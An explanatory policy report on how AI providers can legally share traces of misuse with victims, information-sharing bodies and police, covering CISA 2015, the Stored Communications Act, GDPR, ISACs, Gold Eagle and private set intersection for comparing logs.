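The provider must also have a cybersecurity purpose for sharing, meaning that it aims to protect systems or information. Warning the freight company counts as one. Helping prosecutors punish an attacker who has already stopped is less clearly covered, though other laws may allow it.

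Finally, the provider must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it is directly related to the threat. A person or software can do this. If the attacker's conversation included a colleague's medical problems, the provider would have to remove those lines. If it knowingly left them in, it would lose the act's protection for that disclosure.

### Could a prompt or an account name qualify?

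According to DHS and DOJ, the sender's address, subject line and text of a phishing email usually count as indicators, while the recipients' names usually don't. The agencies don't mention AI prompts, but by the same reasoning, a phishing email that a model wrote should qualify. So should the fixed instructions inside malware such as PROMPTSPY, because other companies can search for them.

The user's messages are harder to classify. A request to make an email sound as if it came from a particular university may be necessary to describe the deception, but the rest of the conversation may be about unrelated personal matters, such as the user's rent. DHS and DOJ warn that user-written content is more likely to contain sensitive information, and they doubt that the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would qualify as an indicator. A complete chat history is more like the hard drive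 than the phishing email, so a provider would need to extract the relevant lines.

It is unclear whether a court would treat a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards as a "method of defeating a security control". The statute defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information, and a safeguard that stops a model from writing malware mostly protects other people's systems.

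An account name can qualify for disclosure if defenders need it. DHS and DOJ give the example of attackers who send phishing emails from one employee's hacked account at a large company. Other organisations can't block the company's whole domain, so they need the exact address. A ChatGPT registration address that also sends phishing emails, as in OpenAI's 2025 case, fits that example closely. The name on the payment card usually doesn't qualify, because defenders can't use it to block an attack.

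Congress could settle some of this by updating the definitions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the current definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He would still like them to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

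### What protection does a provider get?

A company that follows these rules gets strong protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. An antitrust exemption lets competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic exchange indicators. Information a company shares with the government under the act is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators generally can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities.

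A company that shares an indicator with a federal agency is protected from lawsuits if it uses DHS's automated feed, web form or email address, or if it tells its own federal regulator. If it emails the FBI first, it keeps the override of conflicting laws and most of the other benefits, but not the protection from lawsuits. It can avoid this by sending the indicator to DHS and then discussing it with the FBI.

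CISA 2015 covers sharing with most foreign companies but not with foreign governments. A provider could therefore rely on the act to warn a Mexican retailer about an intrusion, but not to warn Mexico's tax authority, though the warning to the tax authority might still be lawful.

The act doesn't require anyone to share information or give a warning. A provider that found 31 of the freight company's machine names in an attacker's session would not violate the act by staying silent.

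### The law that keeps expiring

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years and has since let it lapse twice. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the lapses to 1 October to 12 November 2025 and 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended the law to 30 September 2026, and later to 11 December 2026 through a stopgap funding bill. As of late November, it hadn't agreed on a longer extension.

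The House version of the annual defence bill includes an extension through 2035, and 35 industry groups have asked negotiators to keep it. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul won't support a long-term renewal without a provision that stops federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 sunsets cyber threat sharing without a net* (2025) notes that no general law bans sharing during a lapse, and that companies keep their protection for anything they shared earlier. But anything shared during the lapse loses both the protection from lawsuits and the override of other laws.

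A lapse in CISA 2015 is probably a bigger problem for an AI provider than for most security firms. A security firm that finds a malicious file on a client's computer can usually share the file's hash without revealing anyone's private messages. An AI provider may have found the same file inside a customer's conversation. Without CISA 2015, the provider has to work out again whether the Stored Communications Act covers the conversation and whether an exception applies. The law's first lapse covered most of the time between September 2025, when Anthropic detected GTG-1002, and November, when it reported the operation publicly.

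It is less clear how much the lapses have changed what companies do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies may be less willing to share without the act's protections. Daniel told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His view carries weight, but it comes from a group whose members had already decided to share. AI companies are newer to sharing, and according to Bureaucracy Times, experts told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that uncertainty about liability is a key reason for reluctance to voluntarily share information about AI tools.

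### When police demand the records

Police can compel a provider to hand over records that it may not volunteer. Under the Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. § 2703), they need a warrant for contents that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. The act allows weaker orders for some older contents, but large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for contents of any age since a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored email.

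A subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, is enough to obtain basic details such as the subscriber's name, login times, network addresses and means of payment. Police can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court's permission to read them, and can renew the request for another 90. If the freight company had noticed the break-in during March, a preservation request might have been the most useful step, because providers keep many conversations for only 30 days.

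In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The suspected administrator of several child-abuse websites had told an undercover Homeland Security agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. One prompt was about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to provide information about whoever had entered the prompts, and the company supplied data in a spreadsheet. Investigators had already identified the suspect from other evidence.

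The case didn't involve hacking, but investigators could use the same method after an intrusion, by taking a long prompt from the malware and asking the provider which account had sent it. But a warrant based on a common request, such as "a port scanner in Python", would let police search thousands of innocent people's conversations to find one suspect.

Private parties can also seek records through the courts. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for their copyright case against the company. The freight company could sue its unknown attacker and subpoena the provider for the account holder's details. The conversation would probably be much harder to get, because the provider would be a third party rather than a defendant, as OpenAI was, and the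 Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas.

Foreign police usually have to ask the US government for help obtaining a conversation from an American company, which can take months. The act makes an exception for countries that have a special agreement with the US, such as the UK. Authorities in those countries can send orders directly to American companies in cases of serious crime.

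### Europe and the UK

In European law, the first question is instead whether a trace is personal data. A file hash usually isn't. An email address usually is, and the EU's top court ruled in 2016 that even a changing IP address can be personal data if the company holding it has legal means of finding out who was using it. A provider may therefore need a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to share even a single server's IP address.

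The most likely legal basis for disclosure under the GDPR is "legitimate interests". The provider needs a genuine reason to share the data, the sharing must be necessary, and the person's rights must not outweigh that reason. Recital 49, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, supports sharing for security by recognising a legitimate interest in preventing unauthorised access and the spread of malicious code, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The recital mentions emergency response teams, network operators and security vendors, but not AI providers. An AI provider defending its own service still has much the same argument.

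The provider still has to weigh each item separately. It could easily justify giving the freight company the rented server's address. Naming the account holder would be harder to justify, because the company can lock the intruder out without a name. Sharing the full conversation would be hardest to justify, especially if it revealed the user's health or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

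**Suspected crimes.** Recital 50 recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases, which is weak support for routinely sending police flagged accounts. Under Article 10, a company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law allows it with safeguards. It isn't entirely clear how far this covers suspicions, but sharing a list of "known hackers" between providers would be risky. UK law expressly includes alleged offences, though it allows companies to use such data for some purposes, including preventing unlawful acts. The UK also made crime prevention a "recognised legitimate interest" in 2025, so a company that relies on it no longer has to weigh it against the person's interests, but must still show that the sharing is necessary.

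Sending personal data from the EU to another country needs its own justification. American companies can receive the data by joining the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, but the FBI can't join. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an American court order alone doesn't justify sending data to the US. An American provider could therefore receive a valid US warrant for data that European law forbids it to transfer. Congress acknowledged this kind of conflict in findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, and presented international agreements as a way to resolve it.

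NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, encourages but doesn't require the organisations it covers to exchange indicators, techniques and information about particular attackers. The GDPR still applies to what they share. NIS2 covers cloud companies but doesn't list AI model providers, so whether it covers a provider depends on what else that provider sells. A covered organisation must warn its national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally submit a final report within a month. The directive doesn't require the organisation to find out whether the attacker used AI, so even a detailed report may contain nothing that links the attack to an AI provider.

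The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of the freight company's files probably wouldn't qualify, while an AI-run attack that shut down a power grid probably would. But the definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and a provider might argue that a model that did what a criminal asked hadn't malfunctioned. Even when a provider must report an incident, the act doesn't require it to tell the victim.

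### When should a provider go to the police?

American providers must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but no general US law requires them to report a customer who appears to be hacking. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and few intrusions threaten anyone's life. In most hacking cases, each provider decides when to report.

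The best-known dispute over such a threshold concerns violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company's systems had flagged the account for violent content, and employees had discussed telling the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, which its policy then required for a referral. It contacted the police after the shooting. It later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones. The old threshold failed in this case, but the public doesn't know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, so it is hard to say how many innocent people OpenAI will report under the new criteria.

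A threshold based on physical harm would also exclude most intrusions. A better test for hacking might be whether the logs show an attacker inside a real organisation's network. That would cover the freight company's intruder but not someone who only asked for malware. It would also include professional testers, so a provider would first need to ask the organisation whether it had hired one. Asking would also warn the victim without giving anyone's name to the police.

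### The surveillance objection

The civil-liberties case against routine scanning and referral starts with false alarms. Even a good detector can flag far more innocent users than intruders, and a police investigation is much harder to undo than a ban. Hacking is at least as easy to misread as child abuse, which Google wrongly reported in 2021. A father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's systems flagged the pictures as abuse. *The New York Times* found that the police had cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

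Voluntary referrals can also let police read a conversation without first showing a judge probable cause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed CISA 2015 before it passed, partly because of its vague definitions and broad immunity. People who expect a company to pass on their conversations may stop asking legitimate questions about security, or move to open-weight models that nobody monitors. Attackers can switch to those models too, so routine referral might mostly expose the least harmful users.

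Governments might also extend these searches beyond hacking. A system that finds people who write malware could, with a small change to its instructions, find people who organise protests. The US Constitution offers some protection. Courts generally let a private company search its own systems, but they may treat the search as the government's if officials required it. A law that forced providers to scan for hackers could therefore make the resulting evidence harder to use in court.

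The security argument for disclosure is that a provider may be the only one who knows that a break-in is under way. In the freight case, a warning in March could have prevented the theft. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that CISA 2015 has strengthened American defences by making companies confident that they can legally share what they know. That is plausible, but Daniel's experience of the law's lapses suggests that established groups would keep sharing for some time without it.

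Supporters can also point to the act's privacy record. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspectors' reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act, and GAO concluded that federal agencies had met its requirements for removing personal information. These findings are good evidence about the existing system, which mostly carries technical data in standard fields, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI companies began to send conversations.

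The two sides disagree less about sharing technical indicators than about sharing information about users. A victim needs the server's address, the stolen passwords and the names of the affected machines, and a provider can usually supply these without revealing who the user is. Routinely sending users' names and conversations to the police poses the greatest danger to privacy. In a case like the freight company's, where nobody's life is at risk, the provider could warn the victim the same night without identifying the user. The freight company could take the warning to the police, who could have the provider preserve the conversation while they applied for a warrant.

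## Which bodies pass this information on, and how well do they work?

The provider can warn the freight company because the company's name is in the logs. To warn the attacker's next victim, whose name isn't there yet, a provider has to give its findings to a body that can alert a whole industry.

In another invented case, a provider bans a user one Monday. The user's coding agent had been trying stolen passwords on a hospital's remote-login page from a rented server. The provider warns that hospital, but other hospitals could also block the server's address and search their old logs for it.

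The provider's lawyers take two days to approve sharing the address. On Wednesday the provider sends it to the health sector's information-sharing body, where an analyst checks that it doesn't belong to a popular VPN. The body alerts its members on Thursday. A large hospital's firewall processes the alert automatically and blocks the address within minutes. A smaller member has two technicians, who open the email the following Tuesday. A third hospital isn't a member, so it doesn't receive the alert.

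By Tuesday the attacker may have moved to another server, so blocking the old one could be pointless, but searching the logs for its address is still worthwhile. Suppose the smaller hospital finds that someone logged in from that address ten days earlier. It can now shut the intruder out, and the provider could match the account in its records to a second break-in. But the provider will find out only if the hospital reports back, which no general rule requires.

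### How an ISAC works

The sharing body in this example is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). Weiss (2025), the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, describes ISACs as private organisations that collect and analyse threat information and pass it to their members, such as hospitals, railways, banks and power plants. The financial sector launched the first one in 1999, according to a guest on the podcast AHLA's Speaking of Health Law, and Health-ISAC followed in 2010. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the Space ISAC, told a House subcommittee that members generally run ISACs and provide most of the money.

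A member that finds a suspicious address or email can send it to the ISAC, and can usually stay anonymous. Analysts compare the report with others, remove details that would identify the member, discard addresses that belong to legitimate services, and add advice. In this way, three hospitals that each saw one odd login might learn that they had the same intruder.

Anonymity makes hospitals more willing to report, but it also makes matching harder. A provider that recognises an address in an alert can't directly ask an unnamed hospital for the login time or a copy of the script, which would show whether the match is real or a coincidence. The ISAC's analysts can relay questions and answers without naming either side, but only if they know which hospital sent the report.

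The sender also chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets out how far recipients may pass the information on.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people the sender gave it to |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
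| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A security company that protects forty small hospitals could send them an AMBER alert but not an AMBER+STRICT one. If the provider marked the server's address RED, the ISAC's analyst couldn't alert anyone without asking permission. The protocol isn't legally binding, so a provider that doesn't know who will read its report may choose a stricter label than defenders would like.

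Information moves between industries. In September 2025, Health-ISAC (2025) circulated a series of papers on AI from the financial sector's ISAC. It marked the bulletin TLP:WHITE, the old name for TLP:CLEAR, and the American Hospital Association posted it on its website, where any hospital could read it. But general papers stay useful for months and don't expose anyone, whereas a live server address is more sensitive and becomes outdated much faster.

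### What happened when the law lapsed

ISACs keep most of their members' reports private, so outsiders have little evidence of how much members contribute. The first lapse of CISA 2015, in autumn 2025, was a rough test. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) cites a legislative staffer's estimate that the sharing of threat information might fall by 80 to 90 percent if the law expired.

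At Health-ISAC, however, the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members, Weiss told Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*. He said this sharing had been growing steadily for years. He gave no figures, and six weeks is a short test of organisations that already knew each other. But he wanted Congress to renew the law, so he had more reason to exaggerate the damage than to play it down.

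Sharing with the government suffered more. Weiss said organisations had become less willing to give federal agencies threat information and seemed to be getting less back from the FBI, DHS and CISA. He blamed this partly on the law's lapse, but staff cuts had also removed officials whom security teams knew and trusted, and renewing the law wouldn't bring them back.

In May 2026, CNAS (2026) similarly concluded that information sharing hadn't collapsed but that uncertainty had slowed it. Industry members reported consulting lawyers more often before they shared anything. Attackers may abandon an address within days, so sharing it late can be nearly as bad as not sharing it.

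Federal sharing of threat information had problems before the law lapsed, too. GAO warned in 2023 that these long-standing problems would probably persist, partly because the government hadn't assessed whether to replace some of its existing methods with centralised or sector-specific ones. Four days before the law expired, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reported that CISA had no final plan for its automated sharing after the expiry date.

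Weiss's evidence also covers only members of one ISAC. Smaller organisations often lack the skills or resources to use threat intelligence or contribute any, according to OODA Loop. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, many of which have fewer than five dedicated security staff. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) says these governments have had to handle more of their own defence since federal support for MS-ISAC changed. A town's water utility may therefore receive the right address on time but have nobody to look for it.

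### What exists for AI providers

Most ISACs serve an industry that the US government has designated as critical infrastructure, and it hasn't designated AI. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) covers a report calling for that designation, with the agency CISA in charge. For now, a provider that wants to pass on a finding can choose from several bodies and schemes, but few suit the purpose.

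| Body or scheme | What it mainly handles | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ISACs | Attackers and vulnerabilities | Operating |
| AI-ISAC | Attackers and vulnerabilities, as planned | Apparently not yet open |
| The agency CISA's AI playbook | Incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems | Voluntary guidance since January 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | Software vulnerabilities | Operating since July 2026 |
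| ANCHOR-CI | Advice and discussion | Established in mid-2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats to AI models, their weaknesses and dangerous capabilities | Operating, for member companies |
| OpenAI's pilot with the Center for Internet Security | AI tools for defenders | Announced in September 2026 |

The AI-ISAC, which President Trump's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025, would come closest to filling the gap in the hospital case. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government, which could warn businesses about dangers such as autonomous malware. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

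In February 2026, the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at the agency CISA. He said he knew of no launch date, Nextgov/FCW reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still working out how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and didn't want to duplicate what private companies already had. An episode of the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity explains that a separate organisation already calls itself AI ISAC, so the name could refer to either body.

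IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, argues that existing ISACs can handle AI threats. It already has forums on these threats, and ISACs exchange intelligence through a national council. The argument is persuasive for delivering alerts, because a hospital is more likely to act on an alert from a body it already knows. But ISACs can only pass on what AI providers give them, and a provider's finding may concern a hospital, a bank and a shipping company at once. A small AI-ISAC could give providers a single place to send such findings and leave the existing ISACs to distribute them.

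CISA had already published a playbook in January 2025 for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. It explains how members can volunteer information about incidents and vulnerabilities "associated with AI systems", and what the agency will do with that information. The phrase clearly covers an attack on a hospital's own chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers an ordinary break-in that the intruder planned using somebody else's chatbot.

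ANCHOR-CI is a set of councils in which companies and officials discuss threats. DHS created it to replace CIPAC, a framework it had dismantled 15 months earlier. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes an initial term of two years and a provision for councils in industries that don't fit a traditional sector. Such councils could give AI companies a seat. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the DHS filing omits the liability protections companies had under CIPAC.

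CISA 2015 only partly makes up for this. According to FDD (2026), CIPAC protected joint conversations between several companies and the government, while CISA 2015 protects the sharing of indicators. A provider could give a council the server's address under CISA 2015, but it would be less clearly protected if the discussion moved on to how the attack unfolded and whose safeguards had failed.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats to frontier models, flaws in them and capabilities of concern. This sharing could help a provider recognise an attacker whom another company has just banned. It is less useful for matching accounts to intrusions, because most members have records of AI misuse but not of the intrusions themselves.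 Google and Microsoft also investigate break-ins, but potential victims such as hospitals and utilities don't belong to the Forum.

In OpenAI's pilot with the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, state and local bodies will use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses and decide which to fix first. The Center for Internet Security (2026) doesn't mention OpenAI giving participants information from its misuse records, or participants sending traces of attacks to OpenAI. The pilot may help a town's IT staff keep intruders out, but as announced it won't help anyone work out which AI account an intruder used.

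### Why sharing flaws is different from sharing attackers

The most active new scheme, Gold Eagle, has the same limitation. It grew out of an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury and other departments to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry within 30 days. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, check any that were found and help distribute patches.

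Although the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July as a source of "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information", *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that organisations should still report active attacks through the existing channels. Gold Eagle could therefore tell the hospitals about a flaw in their login software and where to get the patch, but it isn't designed to tell them that a particular server has been trying stolen passwords. A patch works against every attacker who uses the flaw, so it protects hospitals well without showing who attacked them.

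A flaw can still be a useful trace when few people know about it, such as the possible new vulnerabilities that the Hunan group GTG-10007 found in network equipment. If a provider reported one of these to Gold Eagle without recording its link to the account, the manufacturer could fix it. But a responder who later found that someone had used the same flaw in a break-in wouldn't know that a provider had seen an attacker working on it. The provider could keep that link in its own records and let the manufacturer refer responders to it.

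Gold Eagle does show that information can get from AI companies to small operators. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says the water sector's ISAC is taking part and will pass useful findings to its members. The same route could carry attackers' addresses if the government widened the scheme and companies trusted it.

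That trust is uncertain even for vulnerability reports. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says there is little detail on how companies that volunteer information would be protected. He expects them to hesitate most to share flaws that have no fix yet.

AI attacks may not need a channel of their own. In CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance said that "phishing is still phishing" may be the right attitude, though AI might also change something fundamental. That attitude is probably right for the address, which the hospitals can block in the same way whether a person or an AI is using it. Getting evidence back to the provider is harder, and older channels weren't built to do it.

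On 12 November 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Members also discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information. They adopted no rule. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency CISA is missing from the public discussions of the task force, and that experts think this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

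A scheme that covers only AI-powered attacks would also miss many of them, because victims often can't tell whether an intruder used a model. A general duty to report serious attacks would avoid this problem. Congress has already ordered such a duty for critical infrastructure, but the agency responsible, CISA, missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. Bureaucracy Times says the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

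### Europe and the UK

European countries rely more on public bodies. Each EU member state has at least one national computer security incident response team, like ThaiCERT. These teams exchange information through a network that NIS2 provides for, so a provider could give the server's address to one team and ask it to alert the others. Some European industries, including energy, also have their own ISACs.

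The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers a free service called Early Warning. Organisations register their domains and IP addresses, and the centre notifies them when incoming threat information suggests that someone is attacking their networks. This is useful when an AI provider sees an attacker inside a network but can't tell whom to call. The provider could give the network's address to the centre, which would know whether a registered organisation owns it. If the owner hasn't registered, someone would still have to find the right contact.

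### Why companies hold back

Some companies worry that a report will help a rival or attract the attention of competition authorities. An AI provider also has to worry about losing customers if it admits that its model helped someone break into a hospital. CISA 2015's antitrust exemption addresses the concern about competition authorities but not the harm to a provider's reputation. A provider can limit that harm by sharing a server's address without explaining how the attacker used its model, but the analyst who receives the address then has less reason to trust it.

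CNAS uses the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 to illustrate the harm of not sharing information. A financial-sector sharing body knew about the virus hours before the government did but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10 percent of internet-connected devices. CNAS attributes the body's silence to the legal risks that companies faced at the time, but the example doesn't show that fear of lawsuits caused it. The body may not have known whom to call, and better legal protection wouldn't have solved that problem.

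Lawsuits are a more obvious deterrent for victims. Weiss said companies' lawyers fear that details of an incident could be used against the company in a class action, and he wants Congress to protect incident information more explicitly. CISA 2015 protects a hospital from being sued for sharing an indicator, but patients could still sue it for failing to protect their data. This is a particular problem for matching, because a confident match needs the details a hospital's lawyers will least want to release, such as when the intruder got in and what they did. A provider's lawyers may have a similar concern, since the date of its first alert could help a victim argue that the provider should have acted sooner.

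Providers also have to protect their detection methods. If an attacker learns that a certain phrase in a prompt led to a ban, they can stop using it. An ISAC with hundreds of members can't guarantee that nothing leaks. But hospitals don't need to know about the phrase, so the risk of a leak is a better reason for sharing less detail than for sharing nothing.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) draws on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and academia, several of whom named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Its 16 policy options include better sharing of threat information, which according to Bureaucracy Times includes long-term liability protection. The report also relays the point that AI-specific threats are difficult to report under CISA 2015 because the law is older than generative AI. These are experts' judgements and don't measure how much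 companies withhold. They support renewing and updating the law, but Weiss's experience suggests that personal contacts also matter a good deal.

Companies also stop sharing when they get little in return. In Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, its president, Denise Anderson, says that "people have to see the value in the information that's being shared". An AI provider pays for the investigation and takes the legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to hospitals and utilities it may never hear from. If it sends out a hundred addresses and gets no replies, it can't tell whether anyone read them or used them to stop an intrusion.

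ISACs could improve this with little effort by asking members to reply to each alert, saying whether they found the address in their logs and, if so, when it appeared there. The ISAC could pass the replies to the provider without naming anyone. In the invented case, the provider would learn that someone used the server to log in to a second hospital five days before the alert. It could then check what the banned user's agent was doing at the time of that login, and have the ISAC ask the hospital a follow-up question.

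## Can records be compared without exposing conversations?

An ISAC can carry a question from a provider to an anonymous hospital, but only about a trace that one of them has already agreed to reveal, and most traces are never revealed. The freight company's login records list its employees' home network addresses alongside the address of the intruder's server, so the company won't want to send them all to an AI provider on the chance of a match. The provider has even more reason not to share its customers' network addresses. Both would prefer a method that finds the traces they have in common and hides the rest.

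### Exchanging hashes

In the simplest method, each side hashes its traces and sends the hashes instead. The same address always produces the same hash, so matches show up as identical strings, and nobody can calculate an address directly from its hash. *Private Set-Intersection* (Orlandi and Scholl, 2023), a set of lecture notes from Aarhus University, describes this method as common in practice but insecure.

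Hashing is weak protection here because the recipient can guess the addresses. IPv4, the older kind of internet address, allows only 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so the recipient can hash them all, save the results and look up each entry on the list. With a common hash function, the whole table takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. *Measurement of eDonkey Activity with Distributed Honeypots* (2009) described this attack. Web Policy's *Questionable Crypto in Retail Analytics* (2014) reported recovering a phone's MAC address, a hardware identifier with far more possible values, from its hash in 12 minutes for $0.65. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, say the same kind of guessing now recovers a Social Security number in seconds, and there are only about four times as many IPv4 addresses as Social Security numbers.

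Nobody can list every possible email address, but marketing companies hold long lists of real ones. According to Princeton CITP's *Four cents to deanonymize*, a company called Datafinder charged $0.04 to recover an address from its hash.

The two sides could mix a shared secret into every hash. This would stop outsiders from building the table, but either side could still build it because both know the secret. Hashing does work for long random strings. A responder who finds an API key in malware can send the provider its hash, and nobody who intercepts the message can use the key.

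### Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) avoids this weakness by giving each side a secret key that it never shares. In the version based on Diffie-Hellman, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, each side uses its key to mask its own traces and then the other side's masked traces. The order of the masks doesn't matter, so a trace that both sides hold ends up as the same number.

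In this small example, the provider's key is 3 and the freight company's is 5. Each side masks a number by raising it to the power of its own key, dividing the result by 107 and keeping the remainder.

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each trace into a number. The rented server's address becomes 5 on both lists.
2. The provider masks its three numbers and sends the company 18, 84 and 47. For the server, 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 18.
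3. The company masks those numbers with its own key and returns 55, 28 and 30 in the same order. It also sends its own three traces, masked once, as 22, 72 and 92.
4. The provider masks the company's numbers too and gets 55, 32 and 49. The number 55 is now on both lists, and the provider knows that it came from the server's address.

| Holder | Trace | Number | After the holder's mask | After both masks |
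|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Rented server's address | 5 | 18 | **55** |
| Provider | A domain | 8 | 84 | 28 |
| Provider | An email address | 11 | 47 | 30 |
| Company | Rented server's address | 5 | 22 | **55** |
| Company | An employee's home address | 6 | 72 | 32 |
| Company | A supplier's domain | 9 | 92 | 49 |

Anyone could break this example by trying every key. Real systems use such large keys that this is hopeless.

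The provider has learned that the company holds the server's address and two other traces, which the provider can't identify. The company has learned only that the provider entered three traces. If the provider also sends back 55, 32 and 49, the company can find the match too. *PSI based on ECDH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a draft technical specification, lets the two sides agree beforehand whether one or both will get the result.

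If the company gets the result of the comparison, it knows which provider to contact, but an attacker posing as a victim would get the result too. If only the provider gets the result, it can preserve the logs and check who the other party is before saying anything.

PSI finds only exact matches, so it would miss some of the best evidence in the freight case. The script on the company's machine differs from the model's output by one line, which gives it a completely different hash. The two logs record the login two seconds apart, so the times don't match. The same machine name would also fail to match if one side wrote it in capitals. The two sides can agree on a format, round times to the minute and compare scripts line by line. The line-by-line comparison would find 211 matching lines, but many unrelated scripts would also match on a few common lines.

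PSI also can't verify that a party really holds the traces it enters. Orlandi and Scholl ask their students to exploit this as an exercise. A dishonest party could enter all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and learn every such address on the other list. Wang and colleagues' protocol would make this easy to spot, because each side declares the size of its list at the start. A few guesses among a hundred genuine traces would be much harder to notice. For example, someone could add a journalist's home IP address to try to find out whether the journalist used an AI service. The best defences are legal and procedural, such as contracts, audits and a rule that every trace must come from a documented incident.

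### How fast and how cheap is it?

Researchers have applied PSI to threat data since at least 2014, when *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* considered several versions, including one that reveals only how many traces two lists share. The most relevant test on real logs is in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025), which used data from CANARIE, a network that connects Canadian universities and research institutions to the internet. CANARIE's security programme looks for outside addresses that contact several of these institutions within a short time, because attackers often try many related targets at once.

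In the test, each institution turned every address into a fragment that reveals nothing by itself. If three institutions had seen the same address, their fragments combined into a value that a central computer could recognise. The computer identified which institutions had a match, but only those institutions learned the address. Addresses that only one or two institutions had seen stayed hidden.

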